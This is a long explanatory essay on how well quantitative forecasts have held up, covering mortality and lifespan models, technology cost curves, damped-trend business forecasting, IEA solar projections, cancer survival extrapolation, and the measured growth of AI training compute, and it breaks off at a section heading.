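Preventing a child's death adds far more years of life than preventing an old person's, but few children in rich countries now die. The 2024 US life table has 553 infant deaths per 100,000 births. Preventing all of them would add about 79 years for each child saved but raise life expectancy by only 0.44 years.

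### The Lee–Carter method

Many demographers forecast the death rate at each age and then calculate life expectancy from the results. Their standard method comes from a 1992 paper by Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter, who used US data from 1933 to 1987 to forecast as far as 2065, according to the abstract that Hanson (2000) quotes in *Mortality improvements steady over 55 years*. If m(x,t) is the death rate at age x in year t, the model is

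ln m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x)·k(t) + error.

The forecaster first averages the log death rate at each age over all the years in the observation window. This gives a(x), the average age profile. Subtracting a(x) from the log death rates leaves a table of deviations, with a row for each age and a column for each year.

Lee and Carter then summarized that table with one number for each year, k(t), and one for each age, b(x). k(t) measures the general level of mortality in year t, and b(x) measures how strongly the death rate at age x responds to it. A standard matrix technique, singular value decomposition, finds the values whose products b(x)k(t) come closest to the deviations. Many different values would fit equally well, so the method requires the b's to add to 1 and the k's to add to 0. Finally, they adjusted k(t) so that the model reproduced the total number of deaths in each year.

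To forecast, they treated k as a random walk with drift, the model that Farmer and Lafond applied to technology costs. The central forecast therefore just extends a straight line through the first and last values of k, as Girosi and King (2007) point out in *Understanding the Lee-Carter Mortality Forecasting Method*. Putting the projected k back into the model gives a death rate for every age.

For example, suppose k falls from 20 to −20 over 40 years, a drift of −1 per year. If b is 0.03 at age 5 and 0.01 at age 80, the model projects that death rates will fall by about 3% a year at age 5 and 1% a year at age 80. In thirty years they would be at 41% and 74% of their current levels.

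The method assumes that the b's never change, so children's death rates would keep falling three times as fast forever. In many countries the pattern reversed during the twentieth century, as gains among children slowed and those among old people sped up. Girosi and King also prove that the forecast age profile must eventually become unrealistic and less smooth, because death rates at neighbouring ages keep diverging if they decline at slightly different rates.

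A single index works well when death rates at all ages move together. It captured 93% of the variation in deaths of US men from all causes between 1950 and 2000. It captured only 38% for lung cancer among Swedish men and 37% for homicide, so it would be a poor basis for forecasting either.

### How the forecasts performed

In *Lee-Carter mortality forecasting* (2006), Booth, Hyndman and colleagues backtested the original method and four later versions. They fitted each version to data up to 1985 for men and women in ten countries, then compared its forecasts for 1986 to 2000 with the actual death rates.

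All five versions underestimated men's life expectancy, by between 0.6 and 1.0 years on average, but none had a statistically significant bias for women. But the original method's forecasts of women's death rates were typically about 30% too low, averaged over all ages, even though its life expectancy forecasts were only 0.3 years too high. The worst errors were at young ages, where deaths are rare, and small errors in the opposite direction at old ages offset much of their effect. Booth and colleagues call the finer degree of accuracy in life expectancy "largely a matter of luck".

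They also varied the observation window. The longest window began in 1900 or 1921, depending on the country, and the middle one began in 1950 for every country. The shortest began between 1962 and 1976, at a date chosen so that k fell in a nearly straight line. The table gives the average size of the error in life expectancy, in years. The last column gives the error when the forecast starts from the actual death rates of 1985 instead of the model's slightly different estimates.

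| Start of window | Starting from the model's rates | Starting from actual rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 or 1921 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 1950 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 1962–1976 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The shortest windows did best, although some contained only ten years of data. The trend and the age pattern had both changed during the century, so the older data were misleading. The result applies to one 15-year period, and Booth and colleagues caution that a different window might work better for longer forecasts.

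The starting point matters most for short forecasts. Lee and Miller (2001), in *Evaluating the performance of the lee-carter method for forecasting mortality*, used US data for 1900–1989 to forecast 1990–1997. The main source of error was that the model didn't match the actual death rates of 1989, which put life expectancy off by 0.6 years before the forecast began.

*The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates* (2008), a US Social Security Administration working paper, describes a wider test on 16 countries. The test refitted a Lee–Carter model each year from 1980 and forecast up to 25 years ahead. Most life expectancy forecasts were too low. The prediction intervals were too wide for life expectancy, which is unusual, but much too narrow for death rates at the oldest ages. They account for uncertainty in the mortality index k but not in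 how death rates at each age respond to it.

Official forecasters made the same error in Norway. In 1993, Statistics Norway forecast that men's life expectancy would be about 79 in 2050, but it had already reached 81 by 2018. The agency's 2018 forecast for 2050 was 87, eight years higher than the 1993 forecast, according to N-IUSSP, an online magazine about population research.

This history gives forecasters a reason to adjust a Lee–Carter projection upward, but only if the bias persists. Statisticians have cut British projections since 2010, which suggests that the bias may not persist.

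### Evidence that gains are slowing

Global life expectancy gains slowed well before the current debate. *Are Global and Regional Improvements in Life Expectancy* (Hum, Verguet and colleagues, 2015) estimated that the average gain across 166 countries fell from 5.9 to 4.0 months a year between 1950 and 2010. This is consistent with the record line, since countries that are catching up can improve much faster than the leader and then slow as they approach it.

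*Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), by Olshansky and colleagues, examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight longest-lived countries, the United States and Hong Kong, as Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* describes. Life expectancy gains slowed almost everywhere except in South Korea and Hong Kong, whose fastest improvements came within the past 25 years. Olshansky calls the result "a definitive yes" on whether the 1990 argument was right.

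Part of the evidence is weaker than it sounds. *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, from Olshansky's university, UIC, gives the average gain in the longest-lived populations as six and a half years since 1990. Oeppen and Vaupel's record line would have risen by 7.0 years for women and 6.4 for men over the 29 years of the study, so the total gain was almost exactly what their trend implies, though some of it came from South Korea catching up. The study's benchmark for "radical life extension" is also about three years per decade, so a country could follow the record line exactly and still fall short of the benchmark.

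The evidence for slowing is the pattern within those 29 years, and a trend estimated from a single decade is imprecise. The fit of the record line implies that observations typically lie about one year from it. If that scatter is independent from year to year, a slope fitted to ten yearly values would have a 95% interval of about ±2.5 years per decade, which is as large as the trend itself. However, recent data are probably less noisy than nineteenth-century data, and slower gains in several countries are stronger evidence than slower gains in one, although the same influences may affect many countries at once.

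Olshansky and colleagues also estimate that 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in Hong Kong in 2019 will reach 100, compared with 3.1% and 1.3% in the United States. The American figures average 2.2%, close to the 2.1% in the 2024 period life table. This suggests they are also period figures, in which case they can't be evidence about future improvement.

Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher, in *Demographic perspectives on the rise of longevity* (2021), concluded the opposite about the leading countries, writing that the trend of almost 2.5 years per decade "has continued until the present". They looked at the highest national life expectancy in each year, which can keep rising while most of the leading countries slow down, as long as a new leader overtakes them.

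### Forecasts for people born from 1939 to 2000

A slowdown in period life expectancy might be temporary, and might barely affect how long any generation lives. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) therefore examines life expectancy by year of birth in 23 rich countries. It uses observed death rates where available and six forecasting methods, including Lee–Carter, for the rest of each cohort's life.

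Among women born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the best-performing country rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. This is more than the 0.243 of the record line because the two measures treat later improvements differently. At that pace, women born in 1980 would live 100 years on average. All six methods forecast slower gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year for women born from 1939 to 2000, a reduction of 37% to 52%. None of these cohorts is forecast to reach an average of 100. For the 2000 cohort, the forecasts are roughly 10 to 15 years below the old trend.

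Since Lee–Carter forecasts have often been too low, Andrade and colleagues backtested the five of their six methods that were available for the cohorts born from 1919 to 1938. The Lee–Carter forecasts for the best-performing country missed by 2.4 years on average. For the first 20 cohorts after 1938, they fall 3.0 years short of the old trend, so a bias of the same size could explain 79% of the gap. A newer method, CP-splines, missed by only 0.4 years in the backtest and falls 2.75 years short of the old trend, so its past error could explain only 13% of the gap. This is good evidence that the slowdown isn't just an artifact of the Lee–Carter method. But the backtest covers a period of steady gains, so it doesn't show how well any of the methods would have detected a change of pace.

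The strongest evidence comes from ages that need no forecasting. The table uses the CP-splines forecasts to show how much each age group adds to life expectancy with each birth year in Switzerland, often the best performer.

| Ages | Born 1900–1938 | Born 1939–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 5–20 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 20–40 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 40–60 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Over 60 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
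| Total | 0.52 | 0.20 |

About 70% of the slowdown comes from ages under 20, which every cohort in the study has already passed. To restore the old pace, adults would have to contribute about 0.44 years per birth year, twice as much as they did in the earlier cohorts. When Andrade and colleagues doubled the forecast rate of improvement at every age, the total gain rose only to 0.32 years per birth year.

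The old pace is therefore very unlikely to return for people already born, unless medicine greatly reduces death rates among older adults. This conclusion doesn't depend on a biological limit, and Andrade and colleagues don't claim one exists. Olshansky does argue that ageing sets a limit, but he calls it "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" that treatments for ageing might break.

### A limit near 115?

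Maximum lifespan is a separate question from average lifespan. Dong, Milholland and Vijg argued in *Evidence for a limit to human lifespan* (2016) that humans have a natural limit of about 115 years, with rare exceptions. Part of their evidence was the age of the oldest person known to have died each year in France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They split the series at 1995 and fitted a line to each part. The maximum age at death rose by about 0.15 years per year from 1968 to 1994 and fell by about 0.28 years per year from 1995 to 2006.

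The second line has only twelve points, and its slope is not statistically significant (p = 0.27). That p-value implies a standard error of about 0.24 and a 95% interval from roughly −0.8 to +0.25 years per year, which includes the earlier rise of 0.15. The data after 1995 are therefore not enough to show that the rise stopped, let alone reversed.

Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, also has a large effect on the line because her death came near the start of the second period. If the oldest person to die in each of the other years from 1995 to 2006 had been exactly 115, her record alone would have produced a decline of 0.18 years per year. The split was also chosen after looking at the series, so the usual significance tests overstate the evidence for a break, as they did for the supposed pause in global warming.

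A record near 115 doesn't require a limit at all. Suppose 20 people a year reach 110 and then face a constant hazard rate of 0.7 per year, about the level that Belzile and colleagues found from age 108. The expected age of the last survivor is

110 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20)/0.7 = 115.1.

If the number of people doubled to 40, the expected maximum would be 116.1, so even rapid growth in the number of very old people would raise the record slowly. The maximum would have a standard deviation of about 1.8 years across groups of 20, which could easily hide a rise of a year or so over a decade.

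Newman and Easteal (2017), in *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan*, identified further problems. The number of people in the data varied, which affects the maximum age because the oldest member of a smaller group is usually younger. Rounding errors depended on age, and some regressions used the logarithm of zero, which is undefined, where they should have used the logarithm of one. After Newman and Easteal addressed these problems, the evidence for a limit below 125 disappeared. Vijg told *Scientific American* that critics never found flaws in the data, but several of these objections concern the analysis.

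Other researchers have found limits using different methods. *Limits to lifespan growth* fits a mathematical model to life tables for Swedish and Japanese women and estimates maximum lifespans of about 124 and 125 years. Belzile and colleagues discuss a Dutch study that found a finite limit using 285,000 deaths at age 92 or over. The size of the sample is misleading, because 97% of those people died at 101 or younger and nobody had validated the ages. The estimated limit therefore depends mainly on extending a curve beyond nearly all the data.

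The stalled record may instead reflect when today's oldest people were born. In *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts*, McCarthy and Wang (2023) fitted Gompertz's law to each birth cohort in 19 countries, using ages 50 to 100. They then calculated the age at which each cohort's hazard rate would reach two thirds per year, where they assumed it stops rising.

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.005 at age 50 and grows by 9% per year of age. It reaches two thirds at about age 104. If better health cuts the rate at 50 to 0.004 and the growth rate stays the same, the hazard rate reaches two thirds about two and a half years later. But if the growth rate rises to 9.4%, it still reaches two thirds at about 104. More people reach old age in both cases, but the very old are likely to live longer only in the first.

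McCarthy and Wang found that the second pattern was historically the usual one. Among Swedish men born between 1880 and 1910, death rates fell in middle age but hardly changed at the highest ages. For men born after 1910, they fell at all the ages observed so far. Because McCarthy and Wang found similar changes in other countries, they expect that longevity records may rise significantly once people born after 1910 are old enough to break them.

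This explains how the record could stall for decades without a fixed limit. The forecast still depends on a cohort's death rates continuing to follow the curve fitted at younger ages. How far the records rise also depends on what happens after the hazard rate reaches two thirds. McCarthy and Wang assume that it plateaus, which demographers still dispute.

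## Forecasts checked against what followed: technology, business series and cancer trials

Backtests of mortality forecasts use data from a few dozen countries, whose death rates tend to fall together. Researchers have also checked forecasts of much more varied quantities, including the cost of technologies, company sales and the survival of cancer patients.

### What technologies cost

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each possible starting date, they fitted six formulas to the earlier data and compared the forecasts with later costs.

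Of the formulas tested, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Under Moore's law, in its general form, cost falls exponentially with time.

The near-tie has a simple explanation. In almost every series, total production grew roughly exponentially. If cost falls as e^(−mt) and total production Q grows as e^(gt), eliminating t gives

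cost ∝ Q^(−m/g),

which is Wright's law. With m = 0.10 and g = 0.30 per year, for example, each doubling of production cuts the cost by 21%. The two laws give different forecasts only if production stops growing exponentially, which is exactly when a forecaster would want to know which one to trust. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) similarly found that both laws usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

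A formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from their main comparison.

Errors grew steadily as forecasts extended further into the future. The researchers used data from 1977 to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. They expected a typical error of a factor of two for 2020 and about five for 2030.

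Farmer and Lafond asked whether a forecaster could predict the size of such errors. For each technology, they estimated the trend from just five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, starting from every possible year. This gave 6,391 forecasts. The squared errors grew roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/5, where τ is the number of years ahead, which is about as fast as the random-walk formula predicts.

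The formula also matched the size of the errors once Farmer and Lafond allowed part of each year's shock to carry over into the next, but they chose the strength of this carry-over to fit those same errors. When they estimated it directly from the cost series, they got a much lower value, and with that value the formula predicted errors that were somewhat too small for the first six years. The evidence therefore supports the formula's predictions of how errors grow with forecast distance better than its predictions of their absolute size.

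The number of forecasts makes the test look larger than it is, because long series produce far more forecasts than short ones. Going by the lengths of the series, US milk alone supplied 1,270 of the 6,391. Only nine technologies had enough data for even one 20-year forecast, and 54 of the 121 forecasts at that distance were for milk. (Farmer and Lafond did check that giving every technology equal weight left the overall picture unchanged.)

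When Farmer and Lafond increased the window from 4 yearly changes to 16, the errors shrank about as much as they would if the trends were stable. But Booth and colleagues found that the shortest windows did best for death rates. So there is no general rule about how much old data to use, and a forecaster has to test different window lengths on the kind of series at hand.

### Which technologies get into the sample

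Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but they selected them using each complete series, including the years they were trying to forecast, which a real forecaster could not have seen.

Nuclear power was one of the technologies they dropped. Its cost in the United States generally doubled or tripled, and for several decades experts' forecasts were too low by a factor of about three. A test that included more failures like this would probably have found larger errors.

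Both studies also depended on what data were available. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production data, which products that failed early would seldom have. Production rarely fell much in any of their series. The backtests are good evidence about established technologies that keep selling, but much weaker evidence about whether a new technology will become established.

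The choice of technologies can reverse the direction of the errors. In Farmer and Lafond's sample, progress more than about 11 years ahead tended to be slower than forecast. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a comparison for six energy technologies in which every method, whether based on experts or on the two laws, underestimated progress.

The review also describes an apparent success. Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on computer processors from 1970 to 2014, and all the later observations, up to 2018, fell within the prediction intervals. But the fitted period was eleven times as long as the forecast period, so this was a fairly easy test.

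Forecasts based on long records can fail too. According to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010), the cost of building American coal-fired power plants fell from 1902 to about 1970, rose until about 1990 and then levelled off. A forecaster in 1970 who extended the trend of almost seven decades would have wrongly predicted that costs would keep falling.

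Even if plants had kept getting cheaper, the cost of their electricity would have levelled off, because they still needed coal, and the price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years with no long-term trend. Suppose electricity costs 10 cents per unit, 8 cents for the plant and 2 cents for fuel. If the plant cost falls by 5% a year and fuel stays at 2 cents, the total at first falls by 4% a year. Extending that rate for 40 years gives 1.95 cents, which is less than the fuel alone. The actual total would be about 3 cents. Breaking a cost into its parts can reveal a floor like this long before it shows up in the total.

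### Solar power and the levelling off that didn't come

Forecasters can also expect growth to level off too early. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes an annual world energy outlook. pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (2015) reports that in the 2015 outlook, additions of renewable capacity levelled off at 144 gigawatts (GW) a year until 2040. In the 2018 outlook's main scenario, solar additions fell gradually to 90 GW a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

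The world added 605 GW of solar capacity in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Additions of all renewables reached about 800 GW, more than five times the level at which the 2015 outlook expected them to stop growing.

*A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the agency started each new outlook from the latest, higher figure but kept forecasting that yearly additions would stay flat. If additions are really doubling every three years, a flat forecast is half the actual figure after three years and a quarter of it after six, even if its starting point was accurate.

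Some of the inputs were also out of date. The Energy Watch Group, a critic of the agency, pointed out that solar was already as cheap in 2015 as the outlook assumed it would be from 2025 to 2040.

In the agency's defence, its main scenario was a conditional projection that assumed only policies governments had adopted or announced. The solar forecasts are also famous because they went wrong, so anyone who judged the agency by them alone would think it far worse at forecasting than it is. pv magazine describes a study of all the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022, which found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for renewables, especially solar, were much too low.

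The agency again expects a pause, with slightly lower additions from 2026 to 2028 than in the record year of 2025, citing China and the United States, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports a longer-term outlook averaging 540 to 650 GW a year. If additions instead grew by 10% a year from 605 GW, they would average about 1,060 GW a year over the next ten years.

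The old forecasts failed, but I wouldn't dismiss the new one for that reason. Additions can't grow exponentially forever, and anyone who predicts every year that they will level off will eventually be right. But the agency's record is a good reason to ask for specific evidence of a limit, such as grids that can't take more solar power. Solar still supplies only a little over 8% of the world's electricity.

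### Damping the trend

In business and economic data, forecasts that assume a trend will fade are often more accurate than those that assume it will continue. The best evidence comes from forecasting competitions, where researchers apply many methods to the same series and score the forecasts on data they held back.

A common method, due to Holt, estimates a series' current level S and its step T, the amount it grows each period. It updates both after every observation, giving older data less weight. The forecast for m periods ahead is S + mT, so the forecasts form a straight line.

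Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, shrank the step by a factor φ each period. The forecast becomes

S + (φ + φ² + … + φᵐ)T.

If φ is 0.9, the next period adds 0.9T, the one after that 0.81T, then 0.73T. However far ahead the forecast goes, the total growth can't exceed

φT/(1 − φ) = 0.9T/0.1 = 9T.

The damped forecast's total growth therefore levels off at nine times the last estimated step, T. After ten periods the forecast has grown by 5.9T, compared with 10T for the straight line, and after twenty by 7.9T, compared with 20T. With φ = 1 the method is the same as Holt's, and with φ = 0 the forecast is flat.

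Gardner and McKenzie tested the method on 1,001 series that Makridakis and colleagues had used in a competition. The series included company and industry sales, economic statistics and population figures. The forecasts covered six years for the 181 yearly series, eight quarters for the 203 quarterly ones and 18 months for the 617 monthly ones. For each series, the researchers chose the φ that best predicted one period ahead in the earlier data. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the actual value.

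| Periods ahead | Damped trend | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% |
| All distances | 16.2% | 18.1% |

(Between six and 12 periods the straight line's error hardly grows and the damped trend's falls, but the two rows cover different series, since only the monthly ones extend to 12.)

Damping helped most for forecasts further ahead. Part of the gain came from avoiding a few very bad forecasts, since the median errors were much closer, at 8.4% and 8.8% overall. At six periods ahead, the straight line had a slightly lower median error.

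The choice of starting values mattered even more. The competition's organizers had also used Holt's method, but they found their starting values by running it backwards from the end of the series, which often produced negative forecasts. Their average error at 18 months was 48.3%. Gardner and McKenzie started from an ordinary regression line instead, and this change alone cut the error to 24.8%.

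Yearly data give much less support to damping. In a subset of 111 series, the fitted method damped the trend in only about 20% of the yearly series, and its average accuracy there was about the same as the straight line's. It damped the trend in more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly series, and accuracy improved for those. So the advantage comes mainly from forecasts of 18 months or less. Gardner and McKenzie thought it a matter of opinion whether any of the forecasts beyond about 12 periods had practical value.

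Damping the trend in every series can also produce large errors. Another entrant, Lewandowski, did this, with heavier damping for noisier series. Lewandowski's median errors were generally the lowest in the competition, but the average error was high because some forecasts fell far behind series with strong trends.

Solar modules show how large such an error can become. The natural logarithm of their cost fell by about 0.10 a year for 33 years. A forecast made at the start with a damping factor of 0.9 would have limited the total fall in the logarithm to 0.9, so the predicted cost could never have gone below 41% of the starting cost. The actual cost fell to about 4%. Gardner and McKenzie's procedure might have avoided this error by setting the damping factor close to 1, but only if the early data already showed a steady trend.

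Gardner and McKenzie (1989) found that damping also improved forecasts of seasonal series, again mostly at longer distances. A later review, *Exponential smoothing*, concludes that it is still difficult to do better than applying the damped method to every series. According to *Automatic method selection in exponential smoothing*, trying to pick the best method for each series has often led to simpler methods but not better average accuracy.

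This doesn't mean that most trends fade. *Why the damped trend works* (2011) points out that the fitted parameters usually turn the method into one of its special cases, which include a straight line and a flat forecast. The method's success may therefore come largely from its flexibility. The competitions also ranked methods by average performance over hundreds of series, most of them about ordinary business and economic activity. The average result may not apply to an unusual series, such as the early cost of solar modules.

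### Survival beyond the end of a cancer trial

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which drugs are worth their price. A drug's value depends on how much life it adds in total, but a trial may follow patients for only three years. The manufacturer therefore fits a curve to the trial data and extends it over the patients' lifetimes. The choice of curve can determine whether patients get the drug.

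The simplest curve is the exponential, which has a constant hazard rate. In the Weibull model, the hazard rate changes in proportion to a power of the time since the trial began. In the Gompertz model it changes exponentially, as in Gompertz's law for adult death rates, except that after a cancer treatment it may well fall, since the sickest patients tend to die first. A cure model divides patients into a share π whose cancer will not kill them and the rest, who die at a higher rate. Ignoring other causes of death, its simplest form is

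S(t) = π + (1 − π)e^(−λt).

Suppose half of the patients are alive after one year and a fifth after three. The exponential has only one parameter, so it can't match both numbers. The table uses the exponential that matches the three-year number.

| Model | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 58% | 20% | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Weibull | 50% | 20% | 9.2% | 1.7% |
| Gompertz | 50% | 20% | 11.9% | 7.1% |
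| Cure | 50% | 20% | 14.7% | 13.5% |

The last three models match the data exactly, but their ten-year forecasts differ by a factor of eight. This Gompertz curve also never falls below 6%, so a forecaster has to add deaths from other causes to avoid predicting that some patients never die.

### An immunotherapy whose survival curve flattened

The main trial of ipilimumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack tumours, compared the drug plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone in 502 patients with advanced melanoma, a skin cancer. When NICE appraised ipilimumab in 2014, every surviving patient had been in the trial for at least three years. In *Survival extrapolation in cancer immunotherapy*, Bullement, Latimer and Bell Gorrod (2019) fitted a range of models to the three-year data and compared their predictions with the five-year results.

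The company's own model used the trial results for the first two years, then a curve fitted to the remaining survivors until year five, and then the death rates of earlier melanoma patients from a registry. The table compares this model with four of the alternatives. The log-normal and generalized gamma models allow the hazard rate to rise and then fall.

| | Ipilimumab, alive at 5 years | Chemotherapy alone, alive at 5 years | Difference in percentage points | Ipilimumab, alive at 15 years |
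|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 18.1% | 8.1% | 10.0 | – |
| Company's model | 17.5% | 11.0% | 6.5 | 7.0% |
| Weibull cure | 17.4% | 11.1% | 6.3 | 15.1% |
| Log-normal cure | 14.4% | 9.1% | 5.3 | 9.2% |
| Generalized gamma | 12.3% | 5.8% | 6.5 | 3.1% |
| Log-normal | 10.2% | 5.5% | 4.7 | 1.5% |

The survival curve had flattened, and 82% of the ipilimumab patients alive at three years were still alive at five. The best of the splines, which are flexible curves made by joining smooth pieces, had implied only 63%. With roughly 55 survivors at three years, chance could explain a gap of about ten percentage points, but it is unlikely to explain the observed gap of 19.

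Bullement and colleagues attribute the success of the company's model and the cure models to outside information. These models used registry data or general population death rates, while the splines used only the trial data. The explanation is plausible, although this was a single trial. A closer fit to the early data didn't guarantee a better forecast. The log-normal cure model fitted the three-year data considerably better than the Weibull cure model but missed the five-year result by more.

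The most accurate forecasts of survival on ipilimumab weren't much better at forecasting its benefit. The company's model was nearly right for patients on the drug but too optimistic about those on chemotherapy alone. The generalized gamma was too pessimistic about both groups and ended up with the same difference, 6.5 points. In fact, all ten models that Bullement and colleagues compared put the five-year difference below the observed 10 points. (With about 250 patients in each group, chance alone could shift that difference by about six points either way.)

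Five-year results also can't show which model is right about later survival. The company's model and the Weibull cure model differed by only 0.1 points at five years, but the Weibull cure model predicts more than twice as many patients alive at 15 years. In a newer melanoma trial, *Long-Term Outcomes With Nivolumab Plus Ipilimumab or Nivolumab Alone Versus Ipilimumab* reports that 22% to 25% of patients given only ipilimumab were alive after six and a half years, depending on whether the tumour had a particular mutation. This fits a lasting plateau in survival, but the patients were different and the treatments available to them afterwards may have been better.

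### Is this error typical?

Bullement, Willis and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of survival extrapolation in immuno-oncology using multiple pre-planned data cuts*, compared forecasts across four successive sets of results from a trial of avelumab, an immunotherapy, in 88 patients with a rare skin cancer. After three years, 32.1% of the patients were alive. With a minimum follow-up of 12 months, the best-fitting model, a log-normal, forecast 21.9%, and a spline that fitted slightly worse forecast 25.5%. With 24 months of follow-up, the best-fitting model forecast 30.1%. Every forecast from the three earlier sets of results was too low, though with so few patients, chance could shift the 32.1% by about ten points.

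Standard measures of fit were little help in choosing between the early forecasts. At 12 months, the log-normal model scored only 1.6 points better than the spline on the Akaike criterion, a negligible difference. Doctors already had reason to expect some patients to survive for a long time, which favoured the spline. By the time the spline also scored better, much of what the forecast was supposed to predict had already happened.

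*A review and validation of overall survival extrapolation in health technology assessments* (2018) covers 11 NICE appraisals of immunotherapies. Ten had survival data at the time, and later results extended the record by 18 months on average. Halfway through the additional period, the companies' survival forecasts were too low by an average of 1.9 percentage points, with individual errors ranging from 9.2 points too low to 4.6 too high. The independent reviewers had generally criticized the companies' choices, but the five forecasts they preferred were all too low, by 2.7 points on average.

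These errors are fairly small, but the forecasts had to reach only nine months beyond the original data on average, while the decisions depended on what would happen over decades. Even the end of the original record was unreliable, because few patients had been followed that long. Later results changed the estimated share alive at that point by up to 9.6 percentage points.

Monnickendam, in *Assessing the Performance of Alternative Methods for Estimating Long-Term Survival Benefit*, applied 13 models to early results from immunotherapy trials. In 184 of 271 cases, the model underestimated average survival over the longer follow-up. If most models were fitted to every set of data, the 271 forecasts came from only about twenty sets. Forecasts from the same patients tend to fail together, so the result is weaker evidence of a bias than it would be if all 271 were independent.

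Monnickendam also found that cure models gave unreliable results on early data and recommended against using them. This is consistent with the ipilimumab result, because a model can work on some trials and not others. A cure model needs enough long-term survivors to estimate π, and a trial whose survival curve has just begun to flatten may have very few.

Forecasts can do well when most of the outcome has already been observed. *Estimating the lifelong health impact and financial burdens* used seven years of data on nearly 43,000 lung cancer patients to project average survival over 13 years. The projections for different types of lung cancer were all too high, by 1.3% to 7.7%. Most of these patients died early, and average survival was one to two years, so the extrapolated part of the survival curve contributed little to the average.

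### What the checked trials leave out

The immunotherapy backtests come mostly from drugs with a plateau in survival, or at least a strong reason to expect one. They also require a company or research group to keep following patients and publish the results. Companies have more reason to do this when patients are living unexpectedly long, and some of the avelumab study's writers worked for the drug's manufacturer. The frequent underestimates are therefore good evidence about successful immunotherapies, but they shouldn't lead forecasters to raise their projections for every new cancer drug.

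A drug's advantage can also fade. Zhu, Hemstock and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Survival Extrapolation with Blended Hazards*, explain that forecasters usually assume the drug will keep reducing the hazard rate as it did during the trial. This is doubtful for immunotherapies that patients must stop taking at a fixed time. Existing methods that let the benefit wane often make unnecessarily rigid assumptions about how it does so.

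Estimates of a drug's benefit can differ by a factor of two depending on the survival model. *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival* describes an appraisal of pembrolizumab, another immunotherapy, for cancers of the oesophagus and nearby stomach. The NICE committee considered four survival models credible, and the models' estimates of the drug's benefit ranged from 0.50 to 1.07 quality-adjusted life years per patient. One quality-adjusted life year is a year in full health.

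NICE typically reviews its decisions after three years. Drugs that receive temporary funding while more data come in get a rigorous second appraisal. Other reviews are seldom thorough, and many of the survival forecasts behind past decisions remain unchecked.

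## AI training compute: a measured rate that was later revised

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Under Moore's law, the computing power of chips doubles about every two years. The 3.4-month figure was widely quoted, and it was thoroughly checked within four years.

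The measurement covered 15 systems, from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two game-playing systems from late 2017. OpenAI chose fairly well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate it. Where possible, its researchers counted the operations directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the length of training and an assumed rate of use, usually 33%. For AlexNet, which trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, the second method gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations and a direct count gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷.

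The two methods don't always agree this well, and OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. But errors of that size can't explain the fast growth. Compute grew 300,000-fold in about 62 months, which is 18.2 doublings, or one every 3.4 months. If the estimate for the largest system were three times too high, the doubling time would be 3.7 months.

Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in growth over longer periods. Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 200,000-fold in five years, compared with about 1,000-fold if it doubles every six months.

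OpenAI thought the trend could last for several more years and warned against being confident that it would stop soon, but it didn't make a five-year forecast. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, according to an analysis by Alex Lyzhov cited in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022). The two systems were about 31 months apart, long enough for compute to grow about 550-fold at the 2018 rate. In November 2019, when AlphaGo Zero was two years old, OpenAI still saw many reasons why the trend could continue, although it said it was very uncertain.

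### Two trends in one line

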